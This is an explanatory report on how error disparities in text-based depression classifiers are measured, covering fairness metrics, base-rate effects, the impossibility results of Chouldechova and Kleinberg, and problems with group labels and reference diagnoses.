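# Unequal error rates in text-based mental health classifiers: how they are tested and what has been found

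## How a classifier infers depression from text, and the two ways it can be wrong

A text-based mental health classifier is a program that estimates, from a person's writing or a transcript of their speech, whether they have a mental health condition. Depression is the usual target. Bleuze reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 in *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (2026), and 148 of them dealt with depressive disorders. Researchers build these classifiers because depression often goes unnoticed, and because people write and speak all the time without anyone having to administer a test.

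Every classifier that infers depression from text makes mistakes, and it may make more of them for some groups than for others, such as men than women, or older people than younger ones. Audits test for this difference, called an error disparity. The comparison an audit makes depends on how the classifier labels a text and on what counts as a wrong label.

### The texts

Most of the research uses social media. Of Bleuze's 201 studies, 133 used posts from sites such as Reddit and Twitter, 62 used material from clinical or semi-clinical encounters, such as interview transcripts and written answers, and 10 used medical records. These records can contain two rather different kinds of text: clinicians' notes about patients and patients' messages to the clinic.

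The interview material comes from few people. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) counted 129 sets of results in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis that excluded studies relying only on social media. Of these, 73 used data from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC) or its offshoots. One widely used part of the DAIC holds 189 interviews, in which people talk to an animated interviewer controlled by a human operator.

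### From words to numbers

Suppose a woman named Ruth fills in an online form that asks, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) asked their participants this question in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*. Ruth writes, "I have been tired for weeks and I do not sleep well. My sister calls and I let it ring." A statistical model works with numbers, so the program first has to convert these 20 words into numbers.

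The simplest way is to count words. A program can record how often each word occurs, or it can use a dictionary that sorts words into categories and record each category's share of the text. The best-known dictionary of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Four of Ruth's 20 words are first-person singular pronouns ("I" three times, "my" once), so her score in that category is 20%. People with depression tend to use these pronouns more. The link is weak but well replicated, according to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* (2021), a review of earlier reviews. It may not hold in every language. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025), a Korean study, pronoun use had no significant association with severity. This may be because Korean speakers often leave the pronoun out,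 or because all the participants already had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

Counting words misses much of what a text means. A dictionary-based count may score Ruth's "well" as positive, although "not" reverses it. It will also detect no emotion in the sentence about her sister, which a human reader might think the most revealing thing she wrote.

Topic models also start from word counts, but they derive their categories from the texts by grouping words that tend to appear in the same documents. They then describe each text by how much of each group it contains. Ruth's answer might score high on a group that includes "tired", "sleep" and "bed". *Head versus heart* (2022), a study of Facebook posts, used both topics and LIWC categories. The 27 LIWC categories associated with both loneliness and depression had correlations with depression no stronger than about 0.16, so a classifier has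 to combine many weak signals.

An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a word or a text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In older embeddings, each word has one fixed list. Newer transformer models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, compute the list using the surrounding words, so "well" in "do not sleep well" gets different numbers from "well" in "well rested". Gu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, which gives 1,024 numbers for each word or piece of a word, and averaged them over the answer. Ruth's two sentences would become a single list of 1,024 numbers, none of which has an easily named meaning.

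With a prompted language model, the user doesn't have to convert the text to numbers or fit a separate formula to examples. The user gives the model the text and an instruction, such as to estimate a questionnaire score or answer yes or no, and the model generates the answer. The model still converts the text to numbers internally. Ling and Chorney (2026), in *Large Language Model in Automatic Depression Detection*, used DAIC transcripts and several open models of under 15 billion parameters. Models of that size can run on local machines, which keeps the transcripts private.

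The newer methods are not clearly more accurate. In the pooled results of Fisher and colleagues, dictionary categories reached 86% accuracy and transformer features 81%, though the 86% comes from only five studies. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found the opposite in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*. Embeddings did much better than traditional features, with a pooled correlation of 0.74 against 0.51, but this result comes from 15 models from 11 studies, with a median sample of 110 people. Neither ranking deserves much confidence. Fisher and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the differences in accuracy one at a time. Only the source of the text was significant, and it accounted for about 14% of the variation.

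### From numbers to a flag

To turn Ruth's 1,024 numbers into a verdict, the program needs examples with known answers, called reference labels. These labels can come from a questionnaire, and studies most often name the Patient Health Questionnaire family. Its nine-item version, the PHQ-9, asks how often in the last two weeks the respondent has had symptoms such as little interest or pleasure in doing things. Each item scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. The common cut-off is 10. According to pooled figures in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (2025), 85% of the people whom a diagnostic interview identifies as depressed score at or above this cut-off, and 85% of the rest score below it.

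Other labels are also in use:

- The PHQ-8 is the same questionnaire without the item on thoughts of death or self-harm.
- The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D) has 20 items about the past week.
- The Beck Depression Inventory is a 21-item self-report questionnaire.
- The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale relies on a clinician to do the rating.
- In a structured diagnostic interview, an interviewer works through the criteria for the disorder.
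- Diagnosis codes are the entries that clinicians make in a patient's medical record.
- A self-declared diagnosis is a user's own statement on social media, such as "I was diagnosed with depression".

All of these labels have faults, and an audit inherits them.

Gu and colleagues had 963 people answer the question and also fill in the PHQ-9. They then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the score as a weighted sum:

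predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

The x's are the numbers in the embedding and the b's are weights. The fitting procedure picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty matters because there are more weights than people. Without it, the formula could reproduce all 963 known scores and still predict the next person's score badly. For the same reason, the researchers measured accuracy only on answers they had held back from the fitting.

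For answers of about a paragraph, predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores correlated at 0.69. That is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, but individual predictions can still be far off. The actual scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so a correlation of 0.69 implies that the errors around the best prediction have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. The conventional PHQ-9 severity bands (mild, moderate and so on) are only 5 points wide.

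Suppose the formula gives Ruth a score of 12.4. Some systems report only the score. Most convert it to a yes or no, as in 100 of the 129 results in Fisher and colleagues' review. The program compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 10, it flags Ruth, but at 13 it would not flag her for the same text. Whether the flag is right depends on the reference label, here Ruth's own PHQ-9 total. The program has correctly identified a case if her total is 14, but has raised a false alarm if it is 7.

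No threshold can eliminate both kinds of error when the scores of people with and without depression overlap, as they do even on the PHQ-9. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) combined 100 studies and found that people with major depression averaged 13 points and people without it 4, with standard deviations of 6 and 4. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but leaves more people with depression undetected. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* (2020) reports that, among primary care patients in Botswana, a cut-off of 5 identified 93% of people with depression but correctly ruled it out in only 47% of the others. A cut-off of 10 identified 69% of people with depression and correctly ruled it out in 80% of the others.

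### Four outcomes and two errors

A yes/no prediction has four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for 1,000 people, of whom 100 (10%, the base rate) have depression according to the reference label.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 76 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 256 |
| **Not flagged** | 24 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 744 |
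| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition that the classifier flags, here 76 / 100, or 76%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition that it flags, here 180 / 900, or 20%. Many studies instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (76 + 720) / 1,000, or about 80%. These figures are invented, but they are close to the pooled accuracy of 80% and pooled sensitivity of 76% that Fisher and colleagues found.

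Of the 256 people flagged in the table, only 76 have depression. This gives a precision, the share of flagged people who have depression, of 30%. The pooled precision in the same meta-analysis was 78%. The difference is largely due to the base rate, because many studies recruit about as many people with depression as without. In a sample of 500 people with depression and 500 without, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give 380 correct flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 79%. A tool would lose most of that precision when moved from the study to the general population.

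When the classifier misses a person's depression, that person doesn't get the follow-up a flag would have triggered, and untreated depression has a worse outlook than treated depression. Missed cases are also harder to notice than false alarms, because nobody contacts the 24 people in the lower left cell. A negative result may persuade some of them that nothing is wrong.

A false alarm causes worry and takes time. In a survey that Gu and colleagues cite, clinicians put the median length of a mental health assessment at 60 minutes, so following up the 256 flags would take about 256 hours, 180 of them spent on people without the condition. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, suggest that humans review positive and uncertain results. Such a review can correct a false alarm, but not a missed case that the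 program confidently marked "no", because reviewers never see it.

When the condition is rare, avoiding missed cases means accepting many more false alarms. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which patients would receive a depression diagnosis within a month of starting cancer treatment. Only 2.7% did. Their best model used structured data such as age and medical history, not text. At a threshold of 1% predicted risk, it caught 90% of cases, but only 4% of its flags were correct, or 24 false alarms for every case found. At a threshold of 10%, 17% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 19% of cases. A model that used only the patients' emails ranked patients by risk little better than chance.

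That email model also shows that a classifier can have high accuracy and still miss most patients with depression. Fisher and colleagues list its accuracy as 92.5% and its sensitivity as 13%. Only 127 of the 4,070 patients in the email data had a depression diagnosis, so a program that flagged nobody would have been right 96.9% of the time.

Accuracy can mislead in the same way about a group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in the table belong to a minority, and that 10 of them have depression, the same base rate as in the majority. The classifier flags 3 of those 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90, so its sensitivity in the minority is 30%. Among the other 900 people, it catches 73 of 90 cases, or 81%. Yet its accuracy is 84% in the minority and 79% in the majority. Judged by accuracy, the classifier appears to work better for the minority, even though it misses 7 of the 10 minority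 members with depression. Fairness measures for classifiers therefore usually start with each group's sensitivity and false positive rate.

### Where the tools stand in 2025 and 2026

Classifiers that infer depression from free text are still used mostly in research. Among the 201 studies, Bleuze found no system that had entered routine mental health care and no rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting. Performance varies widely between studies. Of the models that Zhang, Zhang and Zhang list, one caught 33% of cases, while another caught 96% but also flagged three-quarters of the people without depression.

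The screening chatbots already available to the public are often simpler. Morales Gil and colleagues, who reviewed 18 studies, distinguish rule-based chatbots from generative ones. A rule-based chatbot asks the questions in a standard questionnaire and adds up the scores. One of them, Tess, gave the PHQ-9 to 3,895 adults over 65. A chatbot of this kind doesn't infer anything from the respondent's writing, so its errors are largely those of the questionnaire.

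Generative chatbots do interpret prose, but their results vary more. A review by Morales Gil and colleagues reports sensitivities of 84% to 93% for depression and anxiety. It also includes a study of post-traumatic stress after childbirth in which GPT-3.5, given mothers' written accounts but no examples, caught only 20% of cases. A neural network that the study's researchers trained on embeddings of those accounts caught 85%, but its false positive rate was 25%, compared with 1% for GPT-3.5.

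General-purpose models matter here because anyone can consult them, whether or not their developers meant them for screening. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, searched the literature up to March 2026 and found 66 studies, of which 7 were prospective. GPT-4's pooled sensitivity was 83%, but the range expected in a new setting was 2% to 100%, too wide to be of much use to a clinic. They could pool results only for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were outdated by 2026, so newer systems may do better or fail differently. Leung and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support routine use without supervision.

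There is even less evidence about particular groups. Five of the 201 studies Bleuze reviewed discussed fairness between groups, and only some of those reported separate results by age, sex or race.

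## Measures of unequal error

Researchers compare a classifier's performance across groups using different measures, including accuracy, sensitivity, F1 and correlation with a questionnaire score. The choice matters because the same predictions can give similar results across groups on one measure and different results on another.

### Error disparity and outcome disparity

A definition broad enough to cover many of these comparisons comes from Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, who adapted it from research on standardized tests. They write Y for the true value and Ŷ for the predicted one, and define the error as the absolute difference:

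ε = |Y − Ŷ|

If Ruth's PHQ-9 total is 14 and the formula predicts 12.4, her error is 1.6 points. An error disparity exists when the distribution of these errors, Q, differs between people with different values of an attribute A:

Q(ε | A = i) ≁ Q(ε | A = j)

Because the definition refers to the whole distribution, a program can have the same average error for two groups and still fail it. Suppose a program is off by 3 points for every man, while for women it is off by 1 point in four cases out of five and by 11 points in the fifth. The average error is 3 points for both groups, but only women risk an error big enough to turn a severe score into a mild one.

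An auditor can also test whether errors grow or shrink along a continuous attribute such as age or income, for instance by regressing each person's error on age. If the average error rose by half a point per decade from 4 points at age 25, it would reach 6.5 points at 75. If ages were evenly spread between 25 and 75, an audit that only compared people under 50 with people over 50 would find about half of that 2.5-point difference. However, a straight-line regression could miss a program that did badly on both the youngest and the oldest people.

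An outcome disparity is a different thing. Here the comparison is between the predictions a group receives and the distribution P that it ought to receive:

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

Somebody has to choose this ideal distribution, and for depression the choice is awkward. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, cite two large US surveys. Both found depression to be nearly twice as common in women as in men. On race they disagree: one found no significant difference, while the other found depression about 1.25 times as common among White Americans as among the minorities it covered. A classifier that flags equal shares of White and Black users therefore matches one survey and departs from the other. Shah and colleagues add that the present distribution may not be the right ideal in any case, which makes the choice partly a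 moral one. (They also trace both disparities to four origins, from faulty labels to the fitting of the model.)

Absolute error doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, so it can hide serious differences between groups. Suppose a program scores every man 3 points too low and every woman 3 points too high. The absolute error is 3 points for everyone, so there is no error disparity. But with a cut-off of 10, a man whose true score is 12 gets a 9 and is not flagged, while a woman whose true score is 8 gets an 11 and is flagged wrongly. If the ideal is the true distribution of scores, this is an outcome disparity. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024) reports the gender gap in mean absolute error together with the ratio of the shares of men and women flagged, which offers some protection against this problem. Reporting the mean signed error, the prediction minus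 the true value, is a more direct remedy. In this example it is −3 for men and +3 for women.

Signed error can't replace absolute error, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of depression severity in English and Chinese. GPT-4o's mean signed error was closer to zero in Chinese (+0.21 severity levels) than in English (+0.29), but its absolute error was slightly larger in Chinese (0.78 versus 0.77). The model underestimated severity more often in Chinese, which offset more of its overestimates.

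Errors can cancel out between symptoms too. *EmoTrack* (2026), which predicts each PHQ-8 item from an interview, scored fatigue 0.46 points too low on average and psychomotor change (moving or speaking unusually slowly, or being restless) 0.46 points too high. These figures come from only 35 people and are not broken down by group. Still, if such errors persisted, a group whose depression showed mainly as fatigue might get totals that were too low, even though the average total looked about right.

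### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

For a yes-or-no prediction, ε is 0 if the prediction is correct and 1 if it is wrong. The average of ε is the share of wrong predictions, so a gap in average error is a gap in accuracy. Accuracy does not distinguish missed cases from false alarms, so it can hide a gap like the one in the earlier minority example.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two conditions that keep the errors apart. Let Y = 1 mean that the reference label is depression and Ŷ = 1 that the classifier flags the person. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in groups a and b:

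Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalized odds requires this and also the same false positive rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The name "equal opportunity" comes from cases such as lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In depression screening, the opportunity is the follow-up a person receives after being flagged. The term's meaning varies between papers. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses it for equal false positive rates, because in its main example, bail, the "positive" outcome is committing a crime.

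Real classifiers never meet these conditions exactly, so audits measure how far they fall short:

equal opportunity difference = sensitivity in a − sensitivity in b

equalized odds difference = the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate, ignoring signs

In the earlier minority example, sensitivity was 30% in the minority and 81% in the majority, and the calculated false positive rates are 10% and 21%. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in sensitivity, which is 51 percentage points. The equalized odds difference is also 51 points, because it is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, and the latter is 11 points. Some software averages the two gaps instead, which would give 31 points.

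Other studies use ratios. *Context Matters* (2026), on detecting depression from video, divides the smaller rate by the larger, separately for sensitivity and false positives, and reports the lower ratio. Here that is 30/81, or 0.37, where 1 would mean equal rates. *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025) treats ratios between 0.80 and 1.20 as acceptable, following earlier work.

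Whether a classifier meets such limits can depend on how the error is expressed. If sensitivity is 72% in one group and 80% in another, the ratio is 0.90 and the classifier passes. But the shares of cases missed are 28% and 20%, a ratio of 1.40, which fails. The range is asymmetrical, so a ratio of 0.81 passes but becomes 1.23 and fails if the groups are swapped. Ratios also exaggerate gaps between small rates. False positive rates of 2% and 4% have a ratio of 0.5, though they differ by only 2 people in 100. Differences in percentage points are easier to convert into numbers of people, which clinics usually need to know.

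With more than two groups, an audit has many pairs to compare. Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik (2022), in *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics*, used ε-differential equalized odds (this ε is not the error defined above). This measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' chances of receiving a given verdict, among people with the same reference label. Zero means equality. Their models scored between 0.76 and 1.61 on the test data, or worst-case ratios of about 2 and 5. The measure reflects only the worst pair, and if a group is very small, its ratio to another group can easily be large by chance.

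The definitions of these terms can also differ between audits, so readers need to check them. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) reports "equalized odds" but defines it as 1 minus the gap in sensitivity, which is a measure of what this report calls equal opportunity. Its figure of 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini reflects a sensitivity of 74% for men and 81% for women, and does not depend on the false positive rates.

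A perfect classifier always meets Hardt and colleagues' conditions, which they count as an advantage. If a classifier instead had to flag the same share of every group, it could not make perfect predictions when base rates differed. But a classifier that flags nobody also satisfies equalized odds, with a sensitivity of 0% in every group. A small gap between groups is therefore reassuring only if the sensitivity itself is acceptable.

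### What the base rate does to accuracy and F1

F1 is a common measure of a classifier's overall performance, and some audits use it to compare groups. It combines sensitivity and precision (strictly, it is their harmonic mean):

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 changes with the base rate even when the classifier's error rates don't. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both women and men, and depression affects 10% of the women and 5% of the men. Its F1 would be about 0.59 for women and 0.43 for men.

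| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 100 | 50 |
| True positives | 80 | 40 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 |
| False positives | 90 | 95 |
| True negatives | 810 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| Precision | 47% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

The classifier is equally likely to flag men and women who have depression, and equally likely to flag men and women who don't. An auditor who looked only at F1 would still conclude that it works much worse for men, because F1 also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, which is common in research samples, F1 would be 0.84.

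*Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) varied the share of positive cases in a dataset and found that the average F1 of a random forest model rose from 0.40 at 10% positives to 0.83 at 50%. This increase is larger than most of the group differences an audit would look for.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for people with the condition and the F1 for people without it, has the same fault, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out. In the table, it would be 0.76 for women and 0.69 for men. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem and is 85% for both. But like any average, it can hide differences between the numbers it combines. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity has the same balanced accuracy, 75%, as one with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, though the second misses four times as many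 people with depression.

Groups with the same error rates can differ in F1 and accuracy if their base rates differ. In their study of Twitter users, Aguirre and colleagues compared F1 across gender and racial groups. One of their two datasets had a control group matched to the users with depression on inferred age and gender, but not on race. Depression should therefore be about equally common among the men and women in that dataset, which makes a gender gap in F1 easier to interpret than a racial one. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that five language models all classified depression more accurately in men than in women. If depression was less common among the men, the models could have had identical error rates for both groups. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% is 87% accurate where the base rate is 10%, and 84% accurate where it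 is 20%.

### Comparing scores instead of flags

Sensitivity and the false positive rate depend on the threshold. If a tool outputs only a score, or if each clinic will set its own threshold, auditors may need a measure that doesn't depend on one. The usual choice is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with depression gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

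A classifier can have the same AUC for two groups but different error rates at a given threshold. Suppose a program predicts PHQ-9 scores that average 12 for women with depression and 6 for women without it, each with a standard deviation of 4. Men's scores are distributed the same way but 3 points lower. The AUC is 86% for both women and men, because lowering every man's score by the same amount doesn't change how men rank relative to each other. At a threshold of 10, sensitivity is 69% for women and 40% for men.

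Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the xAUC for this situation, a measure that compares people across groups. In the example, a woman with depression outscores a man without it 94% of the time, but a man with depression outscores a woman without it only 70% of the time. The 24-point difference shows the shift, which the ordinary AUCs do not show.

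AUC also does not show which people a classifier flags. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, built 880 raters by combining 11 open language models with different prompts and scoring methods, and applied them to 189 interviews. Two raters chosen at random from those with AUCs of at least 0.70 made different flagging decisions for 40% of participants, on average. Much of this disagreement arose because some raters gave higher scores overall, but even raters that flagged the same number of people disagreed about roughly one participant in five. An audit of one prompt may therefore reveal little about another with the same AUC.

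When a program predicts severity, researchers often report the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A correlation depends on how much the scores vary, as well as on the size of the errors. In the study by Gu and colleagues, a correlation of 0.69 meant typical errors of about 5.5 points. Now suppose that the actual scores in some group have a standard deviation of only 6 points, against 7.6 in the whole sample, perhaps because few of its members are severely depressed. With errors of the same typical size, the correlation would be:

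r = √(1 − 5.5² / 6²) = 0.40

The predictions are no further off, even though the fall in correlation from 0.69 to 0.40 looks like a serious failure. Correlation can also miss real errors. If the program scored everyone in a group 3 points too low, the correlation within that group would not change. An audit that reports correlations should also give each group's standard deviation, mean signed error and mean absolute error.

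A program is calibrated by group if, among the people in each group whom it gives a 30% risk, 30% have depression, and likewise for every other risk level. If calibration differs between men and women, a clinician would have to interpret a score of 30% differently for each. For predicted PHQ-9 scores, the equivalent test is whether people with a predicted score of 12 have an average actual score of 12 in every group.

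Calibration alone is a weak guarantee that a model is fair or useful. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, note that a model which gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could exploit this by scoring loan applicants only on their neighborhood, ignoring income and credit history. The bank could then deny loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas even though its scores were calibrated. Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend checking both calibration and how well the model separates people with the condition from people without it. In their case study, which predicted depression diagnoses from demographic data in a national registry, calibration was very good overall, but AUCs ranged from about 0.60 to 0.75 between groups.

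### Why the measures conflict

In the table above, the classifier had the same error rates for women and men, but a flag was right 47% of the time for women and only 30% for men. The reason is arithmetic. Men had half as many cases to find and slightly more people who could trigger a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is unavoidable. Precision (PPV) depends on the base rate p, the sensitivity and the false positive rate (FPR):

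PPV = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × FPR)

Rearranging gives her equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier finds some cases and produces no false positives. In the example, raising men's precision to 47% while keeping their sensitivity at 80% would require lowering their false positive rate from 10% to 4.7%. If that rate stayed at 10%, their sensitivity would have to be 169%, which is impossible.

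Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk far more often than White defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were true. Because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants in the data reoffended, no adjustment could have equalized the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of high-risk labels that were right.

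Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three requirements: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the condition, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, and all three can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

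When base rates differ, the theorem rules out equal error rates together with equal precision, and calibration together with identical score distributions among people with the same true condition. Petersen and colleagues point out that a score can still be calibrated in two groups and have the same AUC in both. Calibrated scores can also produce equal error rates once thresholds have turned them into flags.

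Which measures are equal across groups depends partly on how the groups differ. In the table's example, men and women with depression write alike, as do men and women without it, but fewer men have depression. The classifier then has the same error rates for both groups but lower precision for men.

Suppose that texts are either bleak or ordinary, and that a program flags every bleak text as a sign of depression. Among both men and women, 40% of people who write bleak texts have depression, compared with 2.5% of those who write ordinary ones. If 200 of 1,000 women and 80 of 1,000 men write bleak texts, a flag is right 40% of the time for both sexes. But the program flags 80 of the 100 women with depression (80%) and only 32 of the 55 men with depression (58%). Its false positive rate is 13% for women and 5% for men. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that an accurate score should produce gaps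 like these when risk is distributed differently in two groups, and that equalizing the rates means treating people with the same risk differently.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined these situations and several others. They found that even the best possible model would generally perform unequally across groups. For example, if men and women had the same base rate but expressed depression differently, the best model working from the text alone would not be guaranteed to have equal error rates or equal calibration. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole sample to resemble a given group in its texts, base rate or scores, then checking how much of the gap remains. This can show that differences in the mix of people account for a gap, but it can't rule out that the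 model is poor.

That last limitation weakens the defense of unequal sensitivity. In the example with two kinds of text, the 23 men whom the program missed wrote texts that it classed as ordinary. Those texts may have contained no sign of depression, or they may have contained signs that the program never learned to recognize because few men were in its training data. The flags would be equally precise in either case. A gap in sensitivity means that some people aren't getting help, which is a good reason to look for a cause even though the gap doesn't prove that the classifier is defective.

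### Choosing a measure for screening

The harm an error does depends on what happens after a flag. In screening, a flag normally leads to further assessment, so missing someone usually does more harm than flagging someone by mistake. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2022) chose the equal opportunity difference for this reason in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise suggests comparing false negatives when a test leads to a second look, and false positives for decisions such as detention. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers only cases where a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty, and she notes that the label can be a benefit elsewhere.

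A false alarm could do real harm if a social media company responded to the flag by sending someone to the user's home, or if an employer could see the flag. A group with a higher false positive rate would bear more of that harm, so equalized odds, which compares false positive rates as well as sensitivity, would be the better standard. False positives also matter in ordinary screening, because a developer can close a gap in sensitivity by flagging almost everyone in the group that the classifier serves worst.

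Precision matters most to the people who handle the flags. If 70% of the flags for men are wrong, against 53% for women, clinicians may start to take the flags for men less seriously, and sensitivity that was equal in testing may become unequal in practice. Calibration matters when clinicians base decisions on the score itself. When limited places go to the highest scorers, an audit should also check how many people from each group score above the cutoff. Petersen and colleagues found that groups with lower AUCs tended to get less extreme scores, which could leave them with too few places even if the scores were calibrated.

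Comparing the share of each group that is flagged, regardless of who has depression, is harder to justify as the main test because rates of depression probably differ between some groups. It is more useful when there is reason to distrust the reference labels, since every measure of error depends on those labels being correct.

For most screening tools, an audit should first report the gap in sensitivity between groups at the threshold in use, with the gap in false positive rates beside it. Petersen and colleagues advise reporting each group's figures separately, with their uncertainty, and not only a difference or ratio. If an audit gives a group's sensitivity, false positive rate and base rate, a reader can calculate accuracy, precision and F1 for that group, but a reader who has only the F1 score can't calculate how many people with depression the classifier missed.

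## Where the group labels and the reference diagnoses come from

To calculate a classifier's sensitivity for men over 65, an auditor has to know which people in the dataset are men over 65 and which of those men have depression. Many datasets lack age or gender, and most only approximate who has depression. Mistakes in either the group labels or the diagnoses can shrink the measured gap between groups, enlarge it, or produce one where none exists.

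### Who belongs to which group

The most direct way to get group labels is to ask people. Researchers who recruit participants can ask about age, gender, race and income on the same form as the depression questionnaire. Medical records usually include age and sex, and often race. Social media datasets seldom include any of these details, partly because researchers remove identifying information to protect users' privacy.

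In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) writes that group labels are often incomplete because the institution never collected them, people decline to provide them, or the records are inconsistent. An auditor can leave out everyone without a label, but that is risky if those people differ from the rest. Suppose men who distrust clinics skip the question about race and also write guardedly about their mood. The audit would then exclude the men whose depression the classifier is most likely to miss.

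The alternative is to guess. US lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first factor comes from census tables of surnames. The second is the share of each racial group that lives in the area. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are White. If an area holds 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its White population, a resident with that surname is three times as likely to be Black as White. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, and this assumption fails when relatives live near each other.

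### What wrong group labels do to a gap

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of depression cases in group A and 60% in group B, and that 18% of the people with depression in each labeled group really belong to the other one. The audit would measure these sensitivities:

labeled A: 0.82 × 80% + 0.18 × 60% = 76.4%

labeled B: 0.82 × 60% + 0.18 × 80% = 63.6%

The measured gap is 12.8 points, although the true gap is 20. If a and b are the shares of each labeled group that belong to the other group, then:

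measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive the same kind of mixture for any number of groups.

A labeling method that is 82% accurate can still produce a group in which most people are mislabeled. Among 900 White and 100 Black users with depression, a method that labels 82% of each group correctly would label 244 people as Black, 162 of whom are White. If a classifier's true sensitivity were 80% for White users and 60% for Black users, the measured gap would be only 6 points instead of 20.

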